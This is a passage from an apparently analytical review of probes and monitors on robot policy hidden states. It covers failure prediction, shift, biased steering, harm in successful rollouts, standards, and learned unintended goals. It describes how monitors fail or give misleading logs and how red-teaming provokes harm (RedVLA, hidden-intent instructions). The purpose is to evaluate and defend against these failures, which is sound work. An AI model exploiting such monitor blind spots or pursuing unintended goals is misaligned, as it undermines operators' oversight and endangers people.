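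The main probe was a logistic regression (a linear probe with a sigmoid output). Mahato and Ren trained it on rollouts with the black rectangle to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from those more than 60 steps before it and from all steps of successful rollouts. A simpler monitor took the difference between the average hidden states of failed and successful rollouts and scored each step by how far its hidden state lay in that direction. A third monitor ignored the hidden states and measured how much OpenVLA's action varied when the image moved slightly.

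The table shows how well the monitors ranked the steps within failed rollouts. The two that read hidden states used layer 16, and Mahato and Ren did not refit them for the shaking camera. AUPRC is the average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that lie in the window before a failure, averaged over thresholds.

| Monitor | AUROC, black rectangle | AUPRC, black rectangle | AUROC, shaking camera | AUPRC, shaking camera |
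|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Mean difference | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |
| Action variation | 0.496 | – | – | – |

An AUROC of 0.972 can coexist with many false alarms because the window before a failure is short. It would cover about 3 per cent of the steps in a failed rollout of 500. An AUPRC of 0.352 is roughly ten times what random flags would achieve in such a rollout, but on average about two in three flagged steps still lie outside the window. With the shaking camera, the AUPRC of 0.062 is only about twice the random level.

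The logistic probe lost most of its advantage over the mean difference when the images changed in a new way. When Mahato and Ren also counted the steps of successful rollouts with the shaking camera, the advantage disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.725 for the logistic probe and 0.731 for the mean difference.

The colour change could not test the probes because the policy succeeded in all 100 rollouts. This is strange, since the same policy failed 43 times from the same starting positions with normal images. The paper doesn't explain why changing the colours would prevent every failure.

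### What the probe may have learned instead

The result for the black rectangle does not show that the probe can predict failures in new rollouts. The training and test rollouts used the same tasks, stored starting positions and random seed. Because the seed, task, rollout number and step determine the disturbance to the image, the policy met the same disturbance at the same moments in both runs. If the policy also chose its actions without randomness, the test run was close to a replay of the training run, and the probe could score well by recognising hidden states from its training data. Splitting the data by episode doesn't prevent this, because a rollout and its replay count as two episodes. Mahato and Ren acknowledge the problem and claim only that the hidden states before a failure are separable in hindsight.

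The probe may also have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't reliably do so elsewhere. Elapsed time could be one such cue, as it was for the progress probe. If a rollout fails only because it reaches the time limit, the steps just before the failure are the last ones, and a step counter would rank them above all earlier steps. OpenVLA has no clock, but the images show roughly how far the task has got. A step counter would do less well across rollouts, because failures happen at different times. The paper doesn't report a step-counter baseline, so we don't know how much less well.

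The black rectangle could also provide a cue, because the parts of the scene it hides can change as the arm moves. Its presence alone can't distinguish early steps from late ones, since it is there throughout the rollout. But if the gripper tends to disappear behind the rectangle shortly before a failed grasp, the probe could learn to detect the disappearance. This cue would be useless with a shaking camera, which would help explain the lower score there.

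The remaining AUROC of 0.689 makes it unlikely that the probe detects only the rectangle, but a cue common to both conditions, such as poor image quality or task progress, could produce the same result. The shaking-camera test also reused the tasks, starting positions and seed, so it tested a new disturbance in familiar scenes.

Mahato and Ren trained the probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure but tested it on the last 15, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A high score 18 steps before a failure was correct in training but could count as an error in the test. This mismatch probably lowered the AUROC slightly, so it can't explain why the AUROC was high. Mahato and Ren could correct it without new rollouts because they stored the hidden states and failure times.

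Another test measured how often the probe would warn an operator during clean rollouts. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from all clean steps. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for the next five. The logistic probe at layer 16 raised 3.32 warnings per clean rollout, the fewest of the six monitors tested, while the highest rate was 6.05.

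An operator would soon tire of three warnings per attempt, but these were not necessarily false alarms. "Clean" describes the images, not the outcome, and the policy failed in 43 of 100 clean rollouts without intervention, so some of the warnings may have been correct. Frequent warnings are also likely however good the probe is, because the threshold is a percentile of single steps. The researchers set the threshold and counted the warnings on the same rollouts, so the number of warnings might be different on new ones.

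### What happened when the warnings changed the rollout

In an appendix, Mahato and Ren tried three automatic responses to a warning in rollouts with the black rectangle: giving the robot a dummy action, repeating its previous action, or ending the attempt. The table shows the results for layer 16.

| Response | AUROC, logistic probe | AUROC, mean difference | Warnings per rollout, logistic probe |
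|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.654 | – |
| Dummy action | 0.815 | 0.612 | 10.02 |
| Repeat previous action | 0.740 | 0.610 | 8.44 |
| End the attempt | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.91 |

The appendix does not give task success rates for any of the responses, so we can't tell whether the warnings helped the robot. None of the responses was designed to help it recover. Mahato and Ren also caution that the AUROC for ended attempts can't be compared with the others, because ending an attempt removes the steps that would have followed.

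With the other two responses, the logistic probe became much less accurate when its warnings affected the robot's actions. We would expect this from an intervention-induced shift, since the responses took the robot away from the rollouts used to fit the probe. But the responses also stopped the test run from being a near-replay of the training run, so the probe may have become less accurate simply because it could no longer rely on familiar hidden states. The mean difference, a much cruder summary of the training data, lost only 0.04, so some of the logistic probe's fall from 0.972 may be due to the original figure being inflated.

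The pauses could also have affected the labels, because a robot that keeps receiving dummy actions makes less progress, and lack of progress is one criterion for failure. Separating these explanations would require testing the probe on new starting positions, once with the responses and once without.

The timing of the warnings is another reason for doubt. With the dummy action, the logistic probe's warnings had a lead time of 182 steps, but it was trained to recognise only the last 20 steps before a failure. Ten warnings per rollout suggest that many of them had little to do with an approaching failure, though a warning this early might be useful if the probe had detected a lasting problem.

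Steering can cause the same kind of shift more directly, because it changes the hidden states themselves. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller can edit several layers in a single pass through the network. A probe at layer 10 may then read a state that an edit at layer 9 has already changed, although the researchers fitted both probes on unedited states. Steering also changes the robot's later observations. In the coffee mug test, the controller had to repeatedly guide the robot into a handle grasp, which was rare in the training data.

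Handle grasps still became far more common, so the method worked despite the shift. But the test measured which grasp the robot used, not the probe's accuracy during steering. Zhang and colleagues likewise improved success most when the starting position or camera had changed, even though their probe located objects less accurately in failed attempts. A less accurate probe can still help a controller, as long as the probe's errors don't push the robot in a harmful direction.

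### A biased probe with a height limit

An error in the probe is especially hard to notice when a controller uses the probe's estimate both to choose a correction and to check the result. Suppose Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller has to keep a lift below 0.10 metres, but a change in the camera position has shifted the probe's estimates by 0.08 metres. Suppose also that when the controller edits the hidden state, the real lift changes by exactly as much as the estimate.

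| | Probe reads 0.08 m too high | Probe reads 0.08 m too low |
|---|---|---|
| Lift without the controller | 0.09 m | 0.17 m |
| Probe's estimate | 0.17 m | 0.09 m |
| Change made by the controller | −0.07 m | none |
| Actual lift | 0.02 m | 0.17 m |
| Probe's final estimate | 0.10 m | 0.09 m |

If the probe overestimates the height, the controller lowers a safe lift to 2 centimetres, where the object could hit the edge of a plate. If the probe underestimates it, the controller does nothing while the object rises 7 centimetres above the limit. The final estimate is within the limit in both cases, so an operator who checked only the logged estimates would see no violations.

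In general, a probe with a bias β estimates y + β when the true lift is y. The controller keeps this estimate at or below the limit L, which means that the real limit is

y ≤ L − β

With L = 0.10, a bias of +0.08 makes the real limit 0.02 metres, and a bias of −0.08 makes it 0.18 metres. The controller works as designed but enforces a different limit from the one the user chose.

A safety margin helps only if the possible error is small compared with the limit. To guard against a bias of −0.08 metres, the user would have to set the limit to 0.02 metres. If the probe were in fact accurate, steering would then push down every lift above that height, which would make many tasks impossible. Checking the probe against a separate measurement would work better. The robot's joint sensors give the height of the gripper, so comparing the probe's reading with theirs would reveal the bias during the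 first lift. Joint sensors can't show whether the gripper is holding a mug by the handle or the rim, so to check a probe for that, someone would have to label new camera images from time to time.

### After a policy update

When developers fine-tune a policy or replace it with a newer version, the network may store the same information in different directions. The simplest case is a rotation. For example, a probe with weights w = (3, 4) gives an estimate of 0.18 metres for the hidden state h = (0.02, 0.03). If training rotates all hidden states by 90 degrees, this one becomes (−0.03, 0.02), and the old probe gives 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × 0.02 = −0.01 metres. The hidden state still contains the information, because a probe with weights (−4, 3) would again give 0.18, but the old weights are useless for both prediction and steering.

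Real updates are unlikely to be this simple, and some may barely affect a probe's accuracy. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes carry over from a base language model to a distilled one, a model that learns from another model's outputs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a probe would still work after a company fine-tunes a robot policy on a few dozen of its own demonstrations.

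Refitting the probe is the obvious remedy, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest it for VLA-TuG whenever the policy or the set of tasks changes. Training takes only seconds, and labelling a failed rollout with Gemini costs about one cent. However, their experiments do not include an updated policy, so they do not show how much refitting helps after an update.

How much new data developers need depends on what the probe estimates. If it estimates the position of a bowl, they can run their stored camera images through the new policy, save the new hidden states and reuse the old labels, because the bowl is still in the same place in each image. They can also use these recordings to check the old probe before the robot moves. If the probe predicts failure, they need new rollouts to find out which situations are now dangerous, because the new policy may succeed where the old one failed.

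### Tests that hold out the right data

Before trying to improve a probe, developers need a test that resembles its future use. Splitting the data by episode is not enough when rollouts repeat each other. Mahato and Ren recommend that future work split by starting position and seed, which would have kept near-replays in their study from appearing in both the training and test data. Holding out entire tasks tests whether the probe works on new ones, and holding out a kind of disturbance tests whether it works when the images change in an unfamiliar way.

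Zhu and colleagues always tested their failure predictor on a task that was missing from its training data, but the training data included all seven kinds of change. Mahato and Ren tested a new disturbance on old tasks. Neither OpenVLA study tested a new task and a new disturbance together, which a robot will meet when it moves to another customer's kitchen.

Zhu and colleagues' predictor combines averaged hidden states, statistics about the robot's commands and an estimate of what kind of change has occurred. On the held-out tasks, its AUROC rose from 0.69 after ten actions to 0.85 after sixty. SAFE-MLP, which they retrained on the same data, reached 0.81 after sixty actions. Removing the hidden states lowered their predictor's AUROC to 0.79, and removing the command statistics lowered it to 0.83. The hidden states therefore improved prediction on new tasks, although the commands alone provided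 much of the predictive signal.

The false-alarm rate in Zhu and colleagues' tests depended heavily on which scores could trigger an alarm. When only the score at step 60 counted, the predictor flagged 71 per cent of the eventual failures and 13 per cent of the successes. When one high score at any earlier step was enough to trigger an alarm, it flagged 84 per cent of the failures but 51 per cent of the successes. Comparisons of probes under distribution shift therefore need to use the same alarm rule as the robot will.

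### Training on mixed conditions

If narrow training data cause the problem, more varied data should help. *SAFECAST* tests this by giving the *SAFE* detector extra rollouts with distracting objects, reworded instructions or both. These can go into the detector's training data, its calibration set or both. In simulation, the original data come from LIBERO-Spatial and the test rollouts from LIBERO-plus. On a real arm, the test includes clutter, new objects and new tasks.

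The results use F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of failures that raise an alarm) as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives the average F1 over nine alarm thresholds. The last column shows the F1 score from always predicting failure.

| Policy and setting | Original data | Varied training data | Varied calibration data | Both | Always predict failure |
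|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real arm | 0.409 | 0.584 | 0.448 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

Varied data improved the average in every setting, and changing the training data helped more than changing the calibration data. But with π0 on the real arm, every version of the detector did worse than a rule that always predicts failure. The rule does so well because about 58 per cent of the test rollouts failed, judging by its F1 score. It would be useless in practice because it would stop every attempt, but the comparison shows that a detector can improve by a large relative margin and still be a poor monitor.

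The average also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one meant to allow false alarms in 90 per cent of successful rollouts. At the strictest of the nine thresholds, meant to allow false alarms in 10 per cent, varying the training data raised F1 for π0 on the real arm from 0.169 to 0.453. Varying the calibration data as well reduced F1 to 0.303.

The detectors generally did worse when the researchers pooled a larger set of changes, including new lighting and textures, than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Developers therefore have to choose conditions the robot is likely to meet and test whether each addition helps, rather than add every disturbance they can think of.

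*SAFECAST* also directly tests the move from simulation to reality. On the real arm with π0, a probe trained on simulated rollouts and calibrated on varied real ones reached an F1 of 0.523, while a probe trained and calibrated only on real rollouts reached 0.478. The paper concludes that simulation can replace some of the expensive real training data. But in its main results, a probe trained and calibrated on varied real rollouts reached 0.541, slightly better than the probe trained on simulated rollouts. Simulation may be a reasonable substitute when real rollouts are scarce, but these figures don't show that it is better.

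Language models provide cleaner evidence that varied training data can help, because researchers can rewrite a text much more easily than they can repeat a robot's attempt. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied linear probes that detect deceptive answers. The probes scored above 0.96 AUROC on ordinary test data but were fragile when the data changed. After training on several writing styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. The weakness therefore came from the narrow training data, and a linear probe was good enough for the task.

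However, the improvement covers only one kind of change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's language model struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Training a probe on new writing styles would not necessarily prepare it for much longer texts, and the same applies to a robot's probe that is trained on new lighting and then used on a much longer task.

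### Switching the intervention off in unfamiliar situations

A novelty check estimates whether the current input resembles the training data. If the input doesn't, the system can stop using the probe's estimates to correct the robot. Zhu and colleagues built such a check from the average image and word vectors at the start of a rollout, but they run their failure predictor only when the check finds an unfamiliar input, because they designed the predictor for such inputs.

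The check identified 1,184 of the 1,400 changed inputs and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the normal ones. It detected every camera change but only 61 per cent of new object layouts. Of the 216 changed inputs it missed, 45 led to failures, and the predictor would have stayed off in all of them.

We can use the same figures to estimate the effect of letting the check switch off an intervention. The intervention would stay active in the 216 changed rollouts that the check missed, where its corrections might be wrong. The robot would lose its help in the other 1,184, which contained 604 of the 649 failures (93 per cent). Switching off steering makes sense only if something safer takes over, such as a person, a slow stop or a limit based on the robot's own sensors.

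These results probably also overstate how well the check would work in a new place, because its training data included examples of all seven changes. A simpler check, which used only normal inputs and measured the distance to the nearest one, had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the trained check. The simpler check's conditions are closer to those a developer faces when a kind of change is new.

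Another weakness of both checks is that they examine only the first image, so they can't detect a shift that begins during the rollout, as may happen when the robot's own controller leads it off course. To detect a shift caused by interventions, a check would have to run at every step and compare the current hidden state with those from both ordinary and earlier corrected rollouts.

### Silent trials before activation

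In a silent trial, the probe runs on the robot in its actual workplace and records its alarms, but nothing acts on them. The developers then compare the alarms with what happened. This tests the probe under the real lighting, tasks and policy version, and shows how each attempt ends without intervention. Once alarms stop the robot, nobody can tell whether a stopped attempt would have succeeded, so those attempts have no reliable labels for refitting the probe later.

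A small trial can reveal a serious false-alarm problem. If a probe raises no alarm in 59 independent successful rollouts, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its false-positive rate is below 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But if the policy fails in one rollout out of ten, a trial with 59 successes will include only about seven failures, too few to estimate what share of failures the probe misses. The robot is also unprotected during the trial, so developers should begin with objects that can be dropped safely and keep a person near the stop button.

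A silent trial cannot show what happens once interventions change the robot's path. Mahato and Ren's logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.972 when its warnings had no effect, but only 0.815 or 0.740 when they changed the robot's actions. Developers would need a further trial in which the system acts on a randomly chosen half of the alarms. Comparing the two halves would show whether the intervention prevents failures. An independent measurement of the object or the gripper would show whether the probe remains accurate while the system corrects the robot.

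## What probes can contribute to robot safety

A probe can warn only of the events its labels mark. Most failure probes are trained on labels that record only whether the robot completed its task. If a robot puts a bowl on a plate but knocks a glass off the table while doing so, the rollout counts as a success, and training pushes the failure score down at every step, including the one when the glass fell.

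### Harm in successful rollouts

*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, calls them unsafe successes. Counting collisions would not be enough to find them, because a robot has to touch objects to move them, and many hazards come from how objects are left in relation to each other. For example, a robot can set a full cup down half over the edge of a table without colliding with anything.

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such harm in LIBERO. They added one object to a normal scene, such as a knife or a wine bottle, and moved it closer to the gripper's path over up to ten rounds, until the policy caused a harm chosen in advance, such as grasping or hitting the object. The robot could still complete the task safely. π0.5 caused the chosen harm in 95.5 per cent of rollouts, and in 63.6 per cent it caused the harm and completed the task. A label based only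 on task completion would therefore count two thirds of its harmful rollouts as successes.

These figures suggest that a policy that completes more tasks isn't automatically safer. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of the normal tasks and OpenVLA 76.5 per cent, but OpenVLA-OFT caused harm in 90.5 per cent of the altered scenes and OpenVLA in 64.9 per cent. A policy that reaches its target more reliably is also more likely to reach a knife beside it. Because the researchers searched for scenes that led to harm, the figures don't estimate how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen.

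Harm is also common where nobody has planted a hazard. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six navigation policies that follow written directions through simulated homes. Depending on the policy, 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of successful attempts included contact with a wall or furniture, and the policy with the highest success rate also had the highest share. "Contact" here means that the simulator had to shorten a movement at the edge of the walkable area, so it may have been a light brush. A failure probe with a perfect AUROC would still give all of these attempts low scores, because they succeeded.

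### Probes trained on harm

The obvious remedy is to change the labels. Zhang and colleagues did this when they trained a guard for π0. The guard is an LSTM that reads a vector of 1,024 numbers from π0's action expert at each step. They trained and tested it on 400 harmful and 400 safe rollouts of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with two tasks held out. The weight of the loss on a harmful rollout grows from zero at the first step to its full value at the last, so that the guard doesn't just learn to recognise the opening image. The guard halts the robot when the risk score crosses its threshold.

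| | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rollouts detected, at a false-positive rate of at most 10% | 73.4% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts with harm, no guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Rollouts with harm, guard active | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in normal scenes (points) | 4.1 | 10.0 |

This is the most direct evidence that hidden states can help prevent harm. The guard prevented about two thirds of the harm on familiar tasks and half on unseen ones, though there were only two unseen tasks.

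What the guard learned is less clear. Every harmful rollout contained an added object, but only half of the safe ones did. A detector that responded only to the object would catch every harmful rollout and wrongly flag half of the safe ones. Every safe rollout also succeeded, whereas about 38 per cent of π0's harmful rollouts in the main tests failed. If the training data were similar, some of the guard's skill may come from recognising ordinary failure. A cleaner test would measure how well the guard separates harmful rollouts from safe ones when all of them succeed and contain the added object.

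Harm labels can also be used to train a hazard predictor that doesn't read the policy's hidden states. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on top of a frozen vision-language model that is separate from the policy. It uses camera images, joint readings and the proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is within a short horizon and how soon it would occur. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body (such as a collision or a jammed arm) and for objects (such as a drop or a toppled bottle). Another network chooses, about once a second, whether to carry on, save the current arm position as safe, or return to a saved one.

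With OpenVLA-OFT on 24 simulated tasks, the rate of body hazards fell from 22.9 to 5.7 per cent, while task success stayed at about 68 per cent. When the arm had no clear way back, the system could restore a saved state of the simulation, which is impossible on a real robot. Lou and colleagues describe this only as a fallback, and they also ran the system on a real arm. For two-armed robots, *CoFreeVLA* (2026) reports that estimating the risk of the arms hitting each other cut the average collision rate across six policies from 0.54 to 0.23.

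Some tasks are harmful only because of their purpose. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested π0.5 on ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The policy completed at least 95 per cent of them, about as many as with harmless reasons. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in PaliGemma, the model π0.5 is built on. After robot training, probe AUROC fell by 0.03 for instructions that stated the harmful intent bluntly and by 0.20 for those that only implied it.

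Used as a monitor, the π0.5 probe flagged only 16 per cent of the blunt instructions and 12 per cent of the implied ones, perhaps partly because its threshold was set using few harmless examples. A baseline that only counted the words in the instruction reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the same texts, so monitoring the instruction makes more sense here than monitoring the hidden states. Ready-made text filters are only a partial solution, because they flagged more than nine in ten blunt instructions but at most 6 per cent of the implied ones. Human annotators recognised the intent in 82 per cent of the implied instructions.

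Hidden states may register danger without any training on it, but this is uncertain. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) showed videos of household accidents to three VLAs and measured how unusual the change in hidden states was from one frame to the next. The measure peaked when the harm became visible, more clearly in the vision and language parts than in the part that generates actions. But accidents also involve sudden movement, and only about a third of the effect in the vision and language parts remained after the study controlled for motion and changes in appearance.

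The first predicted action mostly moved the gripper towards the danger. Vo and Phung point out that, without a comparison with calm frames, this can't show how the danger affected the action. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), the source of most of the videos, reports that thirteen policies rarely kept the robot still in hazardous scenes. This isn't surprising, since the networks learned from demonstrations of people completing tasks.

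### Common-cause failure

A probe can fail at the same time as the policy it monitors, because it reads what the policy has computed from its cameras. If the image encoder doesn't register a transparent glass, the policy may drive the arm through it, and the probe has nothing to detect. Safety engineers call a single fault that disables two protections at once a common-cause failure. Ordinary tests can hide this problem, since a probe that detects the glass whenever the encoder does will have a high overall detection rate.

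Suppose a robot would hit a glass 100 times. In 40 of these cases the encoder misses the glass, and in the other 60 the hidden states represent it but the policy still moves badly. A probe detects 90 per cent of the 60 cases and none of the 40. A separate depth sensor detects 80 per cent of each group, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's. Every detection prevents the collision.

| Protection | Collisions left, encoder missed the glass | Collisions left, encoder registered it | Total |
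|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Probe | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Depth sensor | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The depth sensor prevents more collisions than the probe, although the probe is better at the cases it can detect. Adding the probe to the sensor still halves the number of collisions that remain. The extra collisions it prevents are all in the second group, where the policy has information that it doesn't use, as with the policies that ignored a changed instruction. But if either one can stop the robot, the robot will also stop for false alarms from both.

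A system can also depend on the policy in a less obvious way, by relying on it to identify the target object. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the gripper away from every object except the one it is supposed to grasp. The filter identifies that object using a single attention head in π0.5, which tends to attend to whatever the robot is approaching. It adds up the head's attention on each object over recent frames and divides the total by the object's size in the image. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, the filter stops treating it as an obstacle. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle.

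Across four simulated suites with moving obstacles, the filter reduced the average share of rollouts with a collision from 76 to 27 per cent. A simpler filter, which received the obstacle's true position only at the start, reduced it to 71 per cent. With stationary obstacles, the simpler filter did better, with collisions in 21 per cent of rollouts compared with 27 per cent for the first filter.

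The exemption can fail when the policy heads for the wrong object. If a user asks for a plastic cup and the policy heads for a glass vase, its attention will probably be on the vase, so the filter will exempt the one object that needs protection. The rule for unclear cases doesn't help, because the policy may be heading unambiguously for the wrong object. Taking the target from the instruction and locating it with a separate detector would stop the exemption from depending on the policy's attention.

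Measurements from outside the policy are more independent of it and can also predict contact better than its own outputs. Pham and colleagues compared signals for predicting contact within the next three movements. On their main benchmark, clearance computed from a depth camera reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of where the robot had already got stuck reached 0.86 to 0.98. The policies' own outputs, such as how evenly they scored the available actions, ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. The study didn't probe hidden states, which could contain information that the outputs don't.

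Its results also support combining signals with different weaknesses. The record of stuck positions can't warn of a first contact, and the depth camera misses some boundaries. The researchers used each signal to block risky forward movements by one policy in a version of the simulator where obstacles stop the robot instead of letting it slide past.

| Signals used | Success | Success without any contact |
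|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Stuck positions only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the boundaries | 62.6% | 61.3% |

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) covered a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids and kept them away from a hazard tracked by a depth camera. Collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent in simulation. *VLPSA* (2026) extends this kind of filter to the whole body and to objects in the robot's grasp. It improved collision avoidance in every case but made some tasks harder to complete. It also still depends on what the cameras can see, and a depth camera mounted next to the policy's own camera has the same blind spots.

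A separate monitor also has to be accurate. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested general models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on clips of people near robots. None came close to reliable monitoring, and all did worse than a human annotator.

The simplest independent protections don't need to recognise objects. A speed limit works for a glass, a hand or an object nobody anticipated. Because a moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², halving its speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. A probe might distinguish a knife from a spoon, which such limits can't do.

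### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped robot is often unsafe when it is holding something, although most monitors are built on the assumption that stopping makes a robot safe. If an emergency stop cuts the power, brakes lock the joints of a typical arm, but a gripper that holds its load with an electromagnet drops it. If a robot has pinned someone's hand against a table, holding still keeps up the pressure.

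The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after the stop. If the robot is holding a load in the air, category 2 or a slow descent to the table may be the best choice. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, it has to back off.

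A robot can't choose between these responses from a single failure score. Separate estimates for body and object hazards, like those of Lou and colleagues, are more useful, because the robot should retreat if a collision is likely and move lower if an object is slipping. But the gripper's sensors usually show whether it is holding something, and contact sensors can detect a trapped hand. A designer should rely on these sensors first and choose a default response that does little damage if the probe is wrong.

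Timing also limits the options. If a robot executes a full one-second chunk of π0.5 actions at 0.25 metres per second, it moves 25 centimetres before the probe receives a new hidden state. With a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the braking distance would be v²/2a, or about 1.6 centimetres. Most of the distance therefore comes from the delay, which gives a continuously running sensor a large advantage. One sensible design would use the probe's alarm to slow the arm, which does little harm when the alarm is false, and a faster independent device to stop it.

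### What standards and law require

An engineer who designs a protective function has to specify the hazard, the response, the maximum response time and how often the function may fail. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, expresses the permitted failure rate in performance levels. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, required level d by default. The 2025 revision gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions and includes guidance on contact between robots and people that used to be a separate document. The required level depends on the function, not the technology that performs it, so a learned monitor would have to meet the same level as a laser scanner performing the same function.

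No probe study comes near showing that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 340 years on a single robot. Engineers avoid such tests for conventional devices by calculating the device's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. That calculation accounts for broken parts, but not for a probe that runs as designed and gives a dangerous scene a low score.

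If the guard from *RedVLA* worked as well in deployment as it did on familiar tasks, a robot that would otherwise injure someone once every 1,000 hours would do so about once every 2,900 hours. That would be a real improvement, but not enough to justify removing safety fences.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if they ensure a safety function. Control systems with this kind of behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that ensures safety. Under a general rule, a fault in the control system must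 not cause the machine to drop what it is holding.

The term "self-evolving" can be read to include or exclude a probe whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer can largely avoid the question by assigning the safety function to conventional sensors and limits, and using the probe as an additional layer that the safety case doesn't rely on. On current evidence, this is also the better engineering choice.

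### Unintended goals

A robot could also cause harm because it has learned to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. If that goal coincides with the task during testing, neither success labels nor harm labels will reveal it. Researchers have looked for goals and plans inside networks that play simple games, and in some cases have changed the ones they found.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The cheese had always been near the top right corner during training. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers computed a "cheese" direction from the difference between the hidden states with and without cheese in the same maze. When they subtracted this direction, the agent behaved largely as if there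 were no cheese. They also found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the agent to other squares by editing them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, linear probes on the agent's hidden states predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Together, these predictions formed a plan. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the hidden states could make the agent adopt and carry out a different plan, which is evidence that the agent used the information the probes had found.

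In 2026, researchers applied similar probes to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small grids towards a goal square. An MLP probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the model's hidden states. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a different goal, although some of the agreement may be coincidence, since the model had only a few moves to choose from. The model also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of attempts. The researchers decoded the maps and plans but didn't alter them.

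Similar results exist for a robot's immediate target. Park and colleagues used an attention head to identify which object π0.5 is approaching, and edits to sparse features have made a robot go to a different object from the one named in its instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered a robot's choice between objects in the fork-and-blender trials, but they used features they had defined and labelled beforehand. Nobody appears to have recovered an unintended goal from a robot policy's hidden states and then changed it.

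Policies that keep going to the usual object when the instruction names another would be a good test case for probes. Researchers already know what the policy should do and what it does instead, so they could test whether a probe reveals the habitual target before the arm moves, and whether editing the hidden state at that point makes the robot follow the instruction. Goals that extend over many tasks would be harder to study. In a maze, researchers can compute the best route to any square and compare it with the agent's path, which helps them tell a different goal from a simple mistake, but they have no such reference for a robot clearing a kitchen table.
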